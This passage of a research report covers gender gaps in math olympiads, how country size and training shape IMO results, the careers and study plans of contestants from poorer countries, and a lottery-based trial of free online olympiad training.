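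The AMC's scoring complicates this comparison. Under the rules of 2002 to 2006, a student could score exactly 120, a common cut-off on the AMC 10, only by answering all 25 questions and getting 20 right. A score of 119.5 meant 17 right, one wrong and seven blank. The student who qualified may have worked faster or guessed more boldly, and might have behaved differently the next year even without qualifying. To allow for this, Ellison and Swanson compared students within two correct answers of the cut-off, adjusting for the number of questions attempted, and also fitted separate trends on each side of the cut-off.

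| Extra chance of dropping out after just missing the AIME, in percentage points | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Students within two answers of the cut-off | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Separate trends on each side | 3.4 | 4.2 |

Both boys and girls clearly react to the disappointment, since every estimate is at least three times its standard error. The evidence that girls react more strongly is much weaker. The first method gives a difference of 1.9 points with a standard error of 0.9, which is barely statistically significant. The second gives a difference of 0.8 points with a standard error of about 1.4, calculated from the standard errors of the separate estimates for boys and girls, so the true difference could easily be zero.

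Ellison and Swanson (2018) wrote in the abstract of their working paper that the reaction "is more common among girls", but the published abstract has the more cautious wording "may be stronger among girls".

Buser and Yuan's study of the Dutch olympiad found a far bigger difference. After a near miss, girls were 11 percentage points more likely to quit, and boys only 1 point more likely. But the study's standard errors were about 6 points, and the American data contain roughly 100 times as many observations. The American estimates rule out a difference that large. Even by the first method, this kind of disappointment explains only a small part of the widening gap.

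### Girls at the IMO

According to the IMO's *Results*, 81 of the 609 contestants in 2024 were girls (13.3 percent), as were 69 of the 630 in 2025 (11.0 percent). With so few girls, chance typically moves the count by about eight in either direction, so the drop is only weak evidence of a real decline.

The long-run trend is clearer. The counts in the IMO's *Timeline* go back to the first contest, but the gender of many earlier contestants is unknown. The table below therefore gives girls' share twice, once counting contestants of unknown gender as boys and once leaving them out.

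| Contests | Known girls | Share if unknowns were boys | Share without unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1969 | 39 | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| 1970–1979 | 27 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 1981–1989 | 74 | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| 1990–1999 | 250 | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| 2000–2009 | 411 | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 572 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2020–2025 | 405 | 11.0% | 11.0% |

The share of girls at the IMO has risen slowly since the 1970s. At the pace of the last two decades, girls would make up half of the contestants in roughly 300 years. At the first IMO, in 1959, seven countries took part and at least six of the 52 contestants were girls, a slightly higher share than in 2025.

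Countries with strong teams have sent a smaller share of girls to the IMO than other countries. Girls made up 6.8 percent of contestants from a group of about 30 high-scoring countries from 1998 to 2008, compared with at least 7.9 percent at the IMO as a whole. Of the 224 places the United States filled between 1974 and 2008, five went to girls. Three girls filled those places, two of them competing twice.

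The differences between countries can look large. Girls made up 24 percent of the contestants from Yugoslavia, later Serbia and Montenegro, over the same decade or so, while Iran, Japan and Poland sent none. By 2015, Azerbaijan, North Korea and Tajikistan had never sent a girl, according to Education Week (2015). The countries with the most girls per team were Bolivia, Albania, Slovenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Macedonia and Croatia. Four of those six were once part of Yugoslavia, so Yugoslavia's figure is less likely to have been a fluke.

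Researchers disagree about how important these differences between countries are. Andreescu and colleagues, who collected the counts for the high-scoring countries, emphasize the extremes, arguing that exceptionally talented girls exist everywhere and that some countries are much better at finding and training them. Ellison and Swanson emphasize how similar most countries are. The average country in the group sent 4.6 girls among 66 contestants, with a standard deviation of 3.7, compared with the 2.1 that chance alone would produce. They estimate that the underlying share of girls averages 6.5 percent, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points between countries. A country two standard deviations above the average would still have seven boys for every girl.

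These positions are compatible because a typical country that matched Yugoslavia's share of girls would send more than three times as many girls, but its team would still be three quarters male.

### Would a difference in spread be enough?

According to the greater male variability hypothesis, boys' abilities are more spread out than girls', so there are more boys at both extremes even if the averages are equal. Even a small difference in spread can produce a large imbalance at extreme cut-offs, so it helps to calculate how large the difference would have to be to explain the gender gap in these contests.

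Suppose equal numbers of boys and girls have normally distributed scores. The table shows how much larger the boys' standard deviation must be for ten boys to score above the cut-off for every girl who does. In the last column, the boys' average is higher than the girls' by 0.2 of the girls' standard deviation, which is near the top of the range that studies of ordinary school tests report.

| Students above the cut-off | Extra spread needed, equal averages | Extra spread needed, boys 0.2 higher |
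|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 10% |
| 1 in 40,000 | 13% | 8% |

If 1 in 10,000 students pass and boys and girls have equal averages, the 10 to 1 ratio means that about 1.82 of every 10,000 boys and 0.18 of every 10,000 girls pass. On a normal curve, the cut-off is then 3.57 standard deviations above the average for boys and 4.13 for girls. Because the cut-off is the same score for both, the boys' standard deviation must be 4.13 / 3.57 = 1.16 times the girls'.

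Roughly 1 in 10,000 American twelfth graders reach a score of 120 on the AMC 12. The 206 students who scored 130.5 or more were about 1 in 40,000 of two year groups. Boys' scores would therefore need to be between 8 and 16 percent more spread out than girls', and the actual difference is close to that. Among twelfth graders who took the AMC, the standard deviation was 17.8 points for boys and 16.2 for girls, a difference of 10 percent. In ninth grade, the difference was 12 percent.

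The arithmetic therefore works, but it doesn't show where the spread comes from. AMC contestants chose to take the test, so their spread may differ from the whole population's. Training also widens the spread of scores. If more boys than girls spend hundreds of hours on old contest papers, boys' scores will vary more even if their abilities don't.

Greater variability among boys would fit the rising ratio of boys to girls at higher cut-offs and the gap in almost every school and country. It could also explain why the top girls cluster at a few schools. If fewer girls have extreme ability, those who reach the top are more likely to have had exceptional teaching as well.

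A fixed difference in ability fits the high-school years less well, because it should leave the girls' share of the top 500 about the same from year to year, and that share fell by a third between ninth and twelfth grade. Ellison and Swanson consider this hard to reconcile with the simplest biological explanations. A more complicated one could still be true, for instance if natural ability matters more as the mathematics gets harder.

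### Interests, contests, schools and stereotypes

Perhaps many of the girls who could reach the top prefer to do something else. In those years, about as many girls as boys scored 800 on the SAT's reading section, and about 1.4 girls did so for every boy on the writing section. A girl who is excellent at mathematics is therefore more likely than a similar boy to be just as good at another subject. Different interests would explain why girls improve less each year and why some leave the contests late in high school. Contest records can't test this directly, because they don't show what else the girls spent their time on. They also can't separate a girl's own preference from what the adults around her encouraged.

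Some girls may like mathematics but dislike contests. In a laboratory experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund, men were more likely than equally able women to choose to be paid by tournament. Other researchers have found differences between boys' and girls' attitudes to competition in children as young as three. A dislike of contests would help explain why the gender gap among students scoring 100 on the AMC 12 is twice as wide as among those scoring 800 on the SAT. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because twice as many boys as girls score 800 on the SAT, which isn't a contest, and girls make up nearly half of AMC 12 entrants.

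Caution during the test doesn't explain much either. Among students who answered 24 questions correctly on the AMC, a third of the girls left the last question blank, compared with 13 percent of the boys. Leaving it blank is the right decision for a student with no idea of the answer, and it affects the score by only a few points.

The case that schools and coaching matter is stronger among top scorers than elsewhere. Even honors classes rarely cover what a score of 120 requires, so a student who wants one has to ask for special treatment, take an online course or join a math team that may be nearly all boys. Ellison and Swanson speculate that girls are more inclined to follow their school's standard curriculum, or more sensitive to who else is taking part. At a school with dozens of high scorers, a girl can learn advanced material with others without having to arrange it herself, which would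 produce the clusters they observed.

Parents could produce the same clusters if they tried harder to find an elite school for a gifted daughter than for a gifted son. The gap also remains large at good schools. Girls were 15 percent of high scorers at schools with only one high scorer, and between 20 and 26 percent at most schools with many. If every school became like the strong ones, the number of high-scoring girls would rise, but the number of high-scoring boys would rise by more.

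Stereotypes about who is good at mathematics are the hardest cause to test with these data. Other research has linked the gender gap to local culture and to whether girls have female teachers. If stereotypes matter, countries with more equality between men and women should send more girls to the IMO. Ellison and Swanson looked at 91 countries from 2006 to 2008 and found no reliable relationship between how many girls a country sent and its score on the World Economic Forum's index of gender equality. Hyde and Mertz did find a relationship, using more years and only the highest-performing countries. Neither result is strong enough to establish whether stereotypes contribute to the gap.

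Comparing schools or countries can reveal only influences that differ between them. The gap will be similar nearly everywhere if its cause is biological, or if people nearly everywhere think of mathematics as a subject for boys. Its consistency is therefore weak evidence for either explanation, although both sides can cite it. The gap does differ between Yugoslavia and Japan, and between ninth and twelfth grade. These differences are more informative because they show that surroundings have at least some effect.

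### The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad

Some organizers have tried to change those surroundings by giving girls their own international contest. The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) began in the United Kingdom in April 2012. Like the IMO, it lasts two days and its problems require proofs. Each country sends four girls, according to *Career Paths of European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) Medalists* (2026). EGMO's stated aims are to inspire girls to enter national and international competitions, encourage them to become scientists and increase the number of girls on IMO teams.

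EGMO grew quickly. Nineteen countries took part in 2012, according to EGMO 2026's *Opening ceremony* (2026). In 2017 there were 168 contestants on 44 teams, including 11 guest teams from outside Europe. The EGMO 2026 (2026) final report counts 260 contestants on 67 teams, including the first from Iceland, Nigeria and Rwanda. The 2026 contest, in Bordeaux, cost about €1 million, or roughly €3,900 per contestant.

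If EGMO had a large effect on the IMO, it should be visible by now. Adding up the IMO's yearly counts gives these results.

| IMO contests | Girls | Contestants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011, before EGMO | 267 | 2,699 | 9.9% |
| 2012–2016 | 282 | 2,813 | 10.0% |
| 2017–2021 | 306 | 3,065 | 10.0% |
| 2022–2025 | 285 | 2,446 | 11.7% |

The girls' share was rising before EGMO began, from about 7 percent in 2001, then stayed flat for the contest's first ten years. The increase since 2022 may be a delayed effect of EGMO, since a girl who was ten when it began was 17 in 2019, and countries needed time to set up training. But the share since 2022 is only 1.8 percentage points higher than in the years before EGMO, and chance alone could produce nearly that much. The uncertainty is larger still because many contestants compete in several years and are counted each time.

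EGMO could also have had an effect that is not visible in these totals. The IMO added countries during the same period, and if those countries sent few girls, the overall share of girls could have stayed flat while it rose in the countries that joined EGMO. Comparing the IMO teams of countries that joined EGMO early and late would be a better test, although countries that join early may already care more about girls' mathematics.

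EGMO could work in at least two ways. A country that has to find four girls every year has a reason to look for them and train them. Myrto Manolaki, who coached Ireland's EGMO team in 2025, said in The Irish Times' *Ireland's maths gender gap* (2025) that "the very first milestone" is to promote contests like EGMO and enrichment classes for girls. EGMO also gives girls older women to learn from. In 2017, 13 of the 28 coordinators, who help to mark the papers, were women, and four of those women had competed at EGMO. By 2026, 71 percent of the coordinators were women.

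Sherry Gong was on the American teams for both the China Girls' Math Olympiad and the IMO in 2007. Cases like hers can't show whether a girls' contest helps anyone get onto an IMO team, because the best girls in a country would probably qualify for both.

Most EGMO contestants, though, do not compete at the IMO. Even if every girl at a typical recent IMO had also been at EGMO, about 190 of EGMO's 260 contestants would not have been at the IMO. The United States sent three girls to the IMO in 35 years but four to EGMO in 2026. That team finished fifth, with two gold and two silver medals, according to MAA's *US Team Earns Fifth Place at 2026 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad* (2026). A recruiter who looks only at IMO results will see a list that is about 11 percent female and miss most of the girls who have competed in an international olympiad.

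## The International Mathematical Olympiad: country of birth, entry and later careers

Each country can send up to six contestants to the IMO, so a list of contestants has about as many names from Iceland as from China. China has about 1.41 billion people and Iceland about 390,000, so China gets one place for every 235 million people and Iceland one for every 65,000.

### What six places per country do to the pool

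If China and Iceland had the same mix of abilities and trained their students equally well, China, with about 3,600 times as many people, would have about 3,600 students good enough for Iceland's team for every one in Iceland. Roughly 21,700 Chinese students would compete for six places, and all but six would be missing from the IMO list.

An Icelander is therefore far more likely to reach the IMO than an equally able student in China. But once there, the Icelander is less likely to win a medal than the Chinese contestants are. Contestants win medals on their individual total scores, according to *IMO medal boundaries*. In 2026 a gold took 29 of the 42 points, a silver 23 and a bronze 16, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). The same cut-offs apply to China's six students, picked from 1.4 billion people, and Iceland's six, picked from 390,000. If abilities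 followed a bell curve and one person in twenty were the right age to compete, the sixth-best student would be about 5.2 standard deviations above average in China and 3.4 in Iceland.

The results seem largely consistent with this arithmetic. In the rankings on *IMO scores*, a website of past results, China came first or tied for first in 22 of the 33 contests it entered between 1987 and 2021. Iceland's best rank was 32nd out of 42, in 1987, and in 2021 it tied for 94th out of 107.

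Population is only part of the explanation, as some of the 2026 results show.

| Country | People per place (approximate) | Team's rank in 2026, out of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 57 million | 2 |
| Singapore | 1 million | 4 |
| India | 240 million | 7 (expected) |
| United Kingdom | 12 million | 8 (tied) |
| South Africa | 11 million | 67 |
| Luxembourg | 110,000 | 73 |

The United Kingdom and South Africa have nearly the same population but finished 59 places apart. A single year's rank can mislead, however, since South Africa had come 38th the year before. Singapore won three golds, two silvers and a bronze, according to its Ministry of Education (2026). Luxembourg is just as rich but has won only two golds in 41 appearances, and its 73rd place this time was its best result since 2009, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Wins 2 Bronze Medals at International Mathematical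 Olympiad* (2026).

Agarwal, Gaule and Lee (2025), in *Medal Factories*, estimate that population and income together explain about half of the variation in how well countries do at science olympiads and at Olympic sports. Several countries in Africa and the Middle East do worse than their population and income predict. Countries that do well at the science olympiads also tend to do well at the Summer Olympics, so some of the unexplained variation may come from differences in countries' general capacity to find and train teenagers.

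The 2026 contest drew a record number of students, but it would have had 36 more if every participating country had sent a full team. As of 2020, Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo were the only countries with more than 20 million people that had never taken part. Ethiopia sent observers in 2026 to learn how to enter a team, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 to Welcome Record Participation* (2026). Until Ethiopia enters a team, its students can't appear on the IMO list, however good they are.

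African countries have nearly a fifth of the world's people but have won three IMO gold medals in total, one fewer than the US team won in 2026. Between 1981 and 2000, high-income countries had about 15 percent of the world's population but 48 percent of the contestants and 64 percent of the gold medallists. Per person, they sent about five times as many contestants as the rest of the world and won about ten times as many golds.

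### How countries train their teams

Countries that do well at the IMO start training students early. Russia has long had specialized mathematics schools, as well as math circles, where mathematicians or university students work through hard problems with schoolchildren after class. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, attended these specialized schools and earned a perfect score at the 1982 IMO. China lets members of its national training squad enter leading universities without taking the national entrance exam, which gives even students who don't much like contests a reason to train for years.

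India's team trains at a national center in Mumbai. The Free Press Journal's *International Mathematics Olympiad 2026* (2026) reported that India was heading for its fourth top-ten finish in a row, after tying for 52nd place in 2017. The country had well over a billion people in both years, so population alone can't explain the improvement.

South Africa has most of the same stages. SAMF's *International Mathematical Olympiad*, a page from the South African Mathematics Foundation, describes a path that can begin in Grade 4. Older students who score at least 50 percent in the first round of the national olympiad go on to a second, and the top 100 juniors and top 100 seniors reach a final. The best finalists attend intensive camps, where the foundation chooses the team. Yet South Africa has won one gold medal in 35 appearances, according to SAMF's *South African learners earn five international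 honours at IMO 2026* (2026). So a country can have all the stages and still produce very few top scorers. The details of each stage, such as how many schools take part and how good the coaches are, probably matter more than whether the stage exists.

Good coaches are often former contestants, so a country that has rarely done well has few good coaches. Rwanda, which holds four training camps a year, already employs many coaches who went through the program, according to The New Times' *Harnessing the power of math talent in Rwanda*. If each generation of medallists trains the next, countries with an early lead should keep it.

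*From Medals to Momentum* (Lee, 2025) compared countries' IMO results in the early 2000s with those in the 2020s and found that 90 percent of the countries in the top third stayed there. About 11 percent of the middle group rose to the top third, including France, Italy and Mongolia, and 40 percent of the bottom group rose to the middle, including the Philippines and Tunisia.

Some countries may have left the bottom group more because new teams joined the IMO than because they improved. The IMO had 82 teams in 2003 and 112 in 2023. A country that came 60th in both years would have moved from the bottom third to the middle third without overtaking anybody, unless Lee compared only countries that competed throughout. The Philippines, however, did overtake many countries, climbing from 86th place in 2008 to 17th in 2016.

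Mongolia, with about 3.5 million people and a modest income, came 11th in 2021. Korydova and Kruglik, in *Tiny Nation, Big Talent*, attribute its rise to a broad and early search for talent, free training and mentoring by former medallists. Their case study covers a single success, and South Africa also starts looking early, so it can't establish which of the three caused the rise. But Mongolia's result shows that a small country without much money can get into the top 20. Big countries can search broadly too. Brazil's national olympiad reaches 18 million students a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Big Idea*.

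### What happened to contestants with equal scores

People born in poor countries remain at a disadvantage even after reaching the IMO. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, counting each person once, at their last contest. They looked up doctorates in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer database of more than 200,000 mathematicians, and took publications and citations up to 2015 from an American Mathematical Society database.

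The study measures talent by IMO score, where talent means how well someone could solve problems as a teenager, whether through natural ability or practice. Everyone at a given IMO gets the same six problems, so a Vietnamese contestant and a German contestant who each score 25 points have performed equally well. The score also predicts later research. Each extra point is associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate and about 4 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems are the most predictive.

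Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants who had the same score in the same year but came from countries in different income groups, using the World Bank's groups for 2000. The low-income group, which then included India and Vietnam, supplied 11 percent of the contestants. The table shows how each group differed from contestants from high-income countries.

| Contestant's country | Mathematics doctorate | Doctorate from a top-ten university | Publications | Citations |
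|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | −15 points | −3.1 points | −34% | −56% |
| Lower middle-income | −10 points | −2.2 points | −19% | −32% |
| Upper middle-income | −4 points | −2.5 points | −8% | −17% |

Of the contestants from high-income countries, 26 percent earned a doctorate in mathematics and 8 percent earned one at a top-ten university. A contestant from a low-income country had about the same chance of earning a doctorate as a contestant from a high-income country who scored 14 points lower.

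The percentages for publications and citations are somewhat too large because Agarwal and Gaule read differences in logarithms directly as percentages, which overstates large gaps. They added one to each total before taking logarithms so that they could include people with no publications or citations. An exact conversion reduces 34 percent to 29 and 56 percent to 43. Both gaps are about eight times their standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

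Contestants from low-income countries scored about 3 points more on average than those from high-income countries. Many of the poorest countries sent no team, and Agarwal and Gaule suggest that students from poor countries may have had more to gain from doing well.

The same incentive could undermine the comparison. If contestants from poor countries trained harder to reach the same score as those from rich countries, they may have had less mathematical ability. Agarwal and Gaulé think this unlikely, because rich countries presumably have better camps and materials. The longer 2018 version of *Invisible Geniuses* adds that contestants from poorer countries were less likely to have competed more than once, and so had less practice at the IMO. This is rather weak evidence, because a student in a country as large as India could train for years and still make the team only once, given how many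 others want a place.

In the longer version, Agarwal and Gaulé also tested whether medals themselves help contestants' careers. A gold medal might lead to a doctorate by impressing admissions officers, even if the score behind it was a poor measure of talent. They compared contestants who just reached a medal cut-off with those who just missed it. Getting a medal, or a better one, had no detectable effect on doctorates or publications, although the estimates are imprecise.

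Most of the gap between rich and poor countries appears before the research career starts. Among contestants who earned a mathematics doctorate, those from poorer countries published only slightly less, and the difference could be due to chance. Contestants from poorer countries were much less likely to earn a doctorate at home and no more likely to earn one abroad. The gap in doctorates earned at home shrank when Agarwal and Gaulé controlled for how much mathematics the country produced, or for whether it had one of the world's top 100 universities in the subject. Weak universities therefore probably explain part of the gap.

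The gap for low-income countries was smaller among contestants from the 1990s than among those from the 1980s, but it didn't narrow among gold medallists, and the gap for upper middle-income countries grew.

In *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists*, Yuret (2024) reports an online search for 2,785 medallists from 1986 to 2005. Their chance of becoming an academic mathematician didn't depend on their home country's income, although those from richer countries did better as academics. By contrast, Agarwal and Gaule found that medallists from low-income countries were 11 percentage points less likely than those from high-income countries to work in academic mathematics. Yuret's medallists competed slightly later, when the gap may have been smaller, and the studies may also differ in how they counted medallists who couldn't be found. The finding that medallists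 from poorer countries have less research success looks solid, but it is less certain that fewer recent contestants from these countries become mathematicians.

### Did the missing mathematicians do something better?

An IMO medallist who builds software in Hanoi or runs a hospital may do more good than another specialist in number theory. If so, fewer mathematics papers from poor countries would be no loss.

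Agarwal and Gaule concede that they can't rule this out, but argue that IMO contestants have an unusually strong advantage in one activity, so moving them out of it is more likely to be a waste than it would be for all-rounders. They also argue that other mathematicians can't easily replace these contestants. Among people with mathematics doctorates, IMO gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of top-ten universities.

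They also searched online for the current jobs of the 2,272 medallists to trace the missing people. Those from low-income countries were no more likely than others to be academics in another field. They were about 4 percentage points more likely to have a visible job in industry, but the standard error is nearly 3 points, so the true difference could be zero or close to 10. An earlier draft, quoted in Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste*, reported that contestants from developing countries were slightly more likely to take a doctorate in another subject, but the difference was far too small to close the gap. Medallists from low-income and lower middle-income countries were about 9 points more likely to have no online profile that the search could find.

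An engineer at a Vietnamese or Chinese company may not have a page that an English search finds, so a missing profile is poor evidence of a wasted career. The argument from a special talent for mathematics is also open to doubt. More than three quarters of the non-academic jobs in Yuret's study were in software, economics or finance, which suggests that employers in those fields value the same abilities. Agarwal and Gaule themselves later mention an IMO gold medallist who co-founded the messaging service Telegram.

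Recent medallists may be leaving research more often, wherever they were born. In *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up*, the blogger xquant reports that the share of gold medallists who take doctorates fell by about one percentage point a year over roughly 15 years, and guesses that technology and finance have become more attractive. This is an amateur's count, but it fits what Yuret found about jobs outside universities.

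The objection has more force for AI safety than for mathematics. A field-builder should worry about medallists who wanted to do research and couldn't, but has no particular reason to mind if others happily leave number theory for software. Agarwal and Gaule's data can't separate the two groups.

Agarwal and Gaule estimate that the lost work of contestants from poorer countries amounts to about 10 percent of the publications and 17 percent of the citations that IMO contestants might have produced. Their figures exclude the loss of people who never reached the IMO, which they consider a separate problem.

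### Where contestants want to study, and what stops them

In June 2019, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues asked former contestants where they had studied for their first degree and where they would have gone if they could have studied anywhere (*Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, 2021). They received 610 usable answers from 76 countries, mostly through the national organizers.

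| Place of study | Developing countries: wanted | Developing countries: went | Advanced countries: wanted | Advanced countries: went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 25% | 21% | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 15% | 6% | 25% | 12% |
| Other foreign country | 8% | 18% | 3% | 3% |
| Home country | 11% | 51% | 51% | 79% |

Half of the respondents from developing countries studied at home, although only one in nine had wanted to. Some organizers had no mailing list for the survey, and South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa were underrepresented. People who cared about studying abroad may also have been more willing to answer. The true gap between what respondents wanted and what they did could therefore be smaller, but only a very unrepresentative sample would explain all of it.

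Money was the most common obstacle. Among respondents from developing countries who hadn't applied to American universities, 57 percent called tuition or living costs a very important reason. Only about 11 to 15 percent of non-applicants, from developing and advanced countries alike, said the same of the immigration climate. The survey also posed hypothetical choices, such as one between an unfunded place at Stanford and a funded one at Boston University. Respondents from developing countries chose the funded place 81 percent of the time, about 27 percentage points more often than those from advanced countries.

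*Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science* (2021), a set of slides by Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, adds that many students never apply. Universities that offer generous aid but wait for applications will miss these students. Some universities actively recruit, including MIT, which also offers funding. About a quarter of the foreign contestants who moved to the United States to study went there.

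Medallists who move abroad seem to do very well. Medallists from 1981 to 2000 who were working in the United States in 2016 had produced about five times as much mathematics, weighted by citations, as those with the same score and home country who had stayed. But Agarwal and colleagues could identify the current jobs of only 55 percent of medallists and assumed that all the others had stayed at home. People who never published are harder to find, so this assumption probably exaggerates the gap. Among academics alone, those in the United States had produced a little under four times as much, and those who moved to the United Kingdom did no better than those who stayed. The more ambitious medallists may also have been the ones who left.

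*Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) estimates that removing the constraints on migration could raise the scientific output of future contestants by up to 50 percent. This assumes that moving causes the whole difference in output between contestants who move and those who stay, so the figure is better read as an upper limit.

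Visas may be a bigger obstacle now than in 2019. They also depend partly on money, because both the United States and the United Kingdom generally require student visa applicants to show that they can pay their fees and living costs. American officials can also refuse applicants who fail to show that they will leave after their degree. In June 2025 the US government suspended new student visas for citizens of 19 countries, with some exceptions. Iran, which trained Mirzakhani and has often finished in the IMO's top ten, was one of them. In December 2025 the US government extended the restrictions to about 20 more countries, including Nigeria and Tanzania. The British government announced in 2025 that most graduates who apply to stay and look for work from January 2027 will get 18 months instead of two years.

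Students who wanted to study only in America may be able to adapt to these rules by going elsewhere abroad, but the survey suggests that few had prepared for that. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that if the US border closed, the share of contestants studying at home would rise to 71 percent, because most of those bound for America had no offer from any other foreign country.

### What a recruiter can do with the list

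A recruiter who wrote to every contestant at the 2026 IMO would reach students in far more countries than one using any American contest list. Limiting this to gold medallists would remove more than nine tenths of the contestants and leave mostly students from countries with good training.

Recruiters can use contestants' scores instead of medal colors, which are a crude way to choose. Three of the six British contestants in 2026 scored 22 points, one short of a silver, and the study of medal cut-offs gives no reason to think that the missing point will affect their careers.

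In large countries, it makes sense to look below the IMO, at national finals and training camps. The seventh-best student in China is almost certainly better at mathematics than most IMO contestants. In countries with weak training, a recruiter could include honourable mentions, which go to contestants who solve a problem perfectly but don't win a medal. South Africans have won 74 medals and 82 honourable mentions, so this would more than double the number of results to follow up. However, it would also mean accepting lower scores, and scores predict research success, at least in mathematics.

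None of this reaches students at schools where nobody has heard of olympiads. Reaching them takes training or a wider search, such as the African Olympiad Academy offers, and a recruiter with only a mailing list can't provide either.

Students who can't move abroad need a different kind of offer from those who can't afford to. A full scholarship would help a Vietnamese contestant who has a place at MIT but no money, and the survey suggests there are many such students. An Iranian who can't get a visa couldn't use the scholarship, but might still be able to join an online course, work remotely or attend a camp in a country they can enter.

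## A 44-country trial of free olympiad training, and other attempts to widen entry

In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule tested olympiad training by using a lottery to give out free places on an online course. They recruited strong students from 44 countries, focusing on developing ones. If poor access to training holds these students back, a free place on a good course should help.

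### Who the trial reached

National olympiad organizations nominated students who had done well in their contests, usually by passing on a flyer. The typical nominee ranked in the top 20 of 10,000 or more contestants. About 87 percent of the students in Pakistan's extended training squad were interested, compared with about 15 percent in Brazil, where the invitation came through the olympiad for public schools.

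Interested students had to fill in a survey, attend two three-hour online classes and take a two-hour test with nine problems. Those who hardly took part in the classes, or who solved fewer than three or four problems, usually went no further. A pilot group of 77 students from Malaysia, Mongolia and the Philippines skipped the classes and the test.

The 620 students who entered the lottery were 16.5 years old on average and had been entering contests for nearly five years. Girls made up 23 percent, about twice their share at a recent IMO. Seventy-six percent of the students had a parent with a university degree, 57 percent had been abroad for something other than a competition, and 45 percent lived in their country's capital. So most came from poorer countries but not from poor families. The trial could hardly have reached anyone else, because the organizations could nominate only students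 who had heard of a contest, trained for it and done well.

### A course or a book

Agarwal and Gaule put students with similar test scores into groups of four and drew two from each group to receive a place on Intermediate Counting and Probability, an 18-week AoPS course. This gave places to 310 students. Each week had a 90-minute live class, held by text chat, and homework with individual feedback, which together took four to five hours.

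The course covers combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and one of the four main IMO subjects. One topic in the course is inclusion–exclusion. To count the numbers up to 1,000 divisible by 2, 3 or 5, a student adds the number of multiples of each (500 + 333 + 200), subtracts the number of multiples of each pair (166 + 100 + 66), and adds back the 33 multiples of all three, which gives 734.

The other 310 students got the course's textbook as an e-book and a plan for working through it, but no teacher and no homework to hand in. The trial therefore measures how much a taught course adds to a good book, which is probably less than it would add for students with no materials. AoPS's records show that nobody in either group bought a combinatorics course from the company during the trial, so such purchases did not distort the comparison.

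About 20 weeks after the start, both groups could take a new exam with six problems, worth 42 points. The top third of participants won $500 each. Average scores ranged from 5 to 13 points depending on the cohort, and nobody got full marks. Students took the exam at home without supervision. The organizers had thrown out any problem that standard AI tools could readily solve, and they checked the answers for suspicious similarities. Some students may still have cheated, but given the low scores, cheating probably didn't help many of them, and there is no obvious reason why one group would have cheated more than the other.

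### The students who skipped the exam

About 42 percent of the students never sat the exam, and the main analysis gives them a score of zero. Agarwal and Gaule defend this by pointing out that the absentees had done worse on the selection test and had used their course or book less. That makes low scores likely, though students who skipped the exam may still have learned something.

The score assigned to absentees matters because course students were 5 percentage points less likely to miss the exam. With a standard error of 3.9 points, this difference could easily be chance, but it still makes the course look better when every absence counts as a zero. The estimated benefit of the course therefore shrinks as the assumed score rises.

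| Score given to absent students | Effect of a place on the course, in standard deviations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.165 | 0.073 |
| 25th percentile of the book group | 0.137 | 0.058 |
| Median of the book group | 0.113 | 0.054 |
| 75th percentile of the book group | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Predicted from test score and background | 0.143 | 0.053 |

The result loses statistical significance only when the absentees are assumed to have performed at the 75th percentile, which is hard to believe. The prediction in the last row is probably the most realistic assumption, and it gives nearly the same estimate as the headline figure.

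A stricter check drops the best or the worst scorers from the group with better attendance to see how far selective absence could have distorted the result. Agarwal and Gaule chose not to report it because so many students were missing that the range would be wide and could easily include negative effects. The finding that the course helped therefore depends on some assumption about the absentees, although a fairly mild one is enough.

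### What a free place achieved

A place on the course raised exam scores by 0.165 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.31). If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile.

The lottery left the groups slightly uneven. Course students were about three months younger than the book group, and fewer of them had traveled abroad (53 percent, compared with 61 percent). These figures follow the study's table, because its text reverses both differences. Adjusting for age and family background raises the estimate only to 0.173.

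The average is small largely because few students did much of the course. About half of those with a place did a week of work or less, and only 15 percent continued to the end. Participation was this low even though all the students had volunteered, most had already sat through six hours of sample classes, and they had a one in three chance of winning $500.

It was almost impossible to predict who would continue, because all the measured characteristics together explain only about 9 percent of the variation in how long students stayed active. Students with better test scores lasted a bit longer. Girls were active for 0.43 months less than boys with similar scores and backgrounds, a large gap given that the average was just over one month. AoPS's records show when students stopped working but not why. Some may have had enough olympiad training already, and others may have disliked learning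 mathematics through a chat window.

### From 0.165 to 0.66

Agarwal and Gaule also estimate that students who took the whole course gained about 0.66 standard deviations. They couldn't estimate this by comparing students who finished with those who gave up, because those who finished were probably keener and might have done better even with only the book.

They instead used the lottery as what statisticians call an instrumental variable. On average, winning a place raised a student's exam score by 0.165 standard deviations and their time on the course by 1.053 months. If the place improved scores only through that extra time, each month raised scores by 0.165 / 1.053 = 0.157 standard deviations. Over the full course, which lasted a little over four months, that comes to roughly 0.66 standard deviations.

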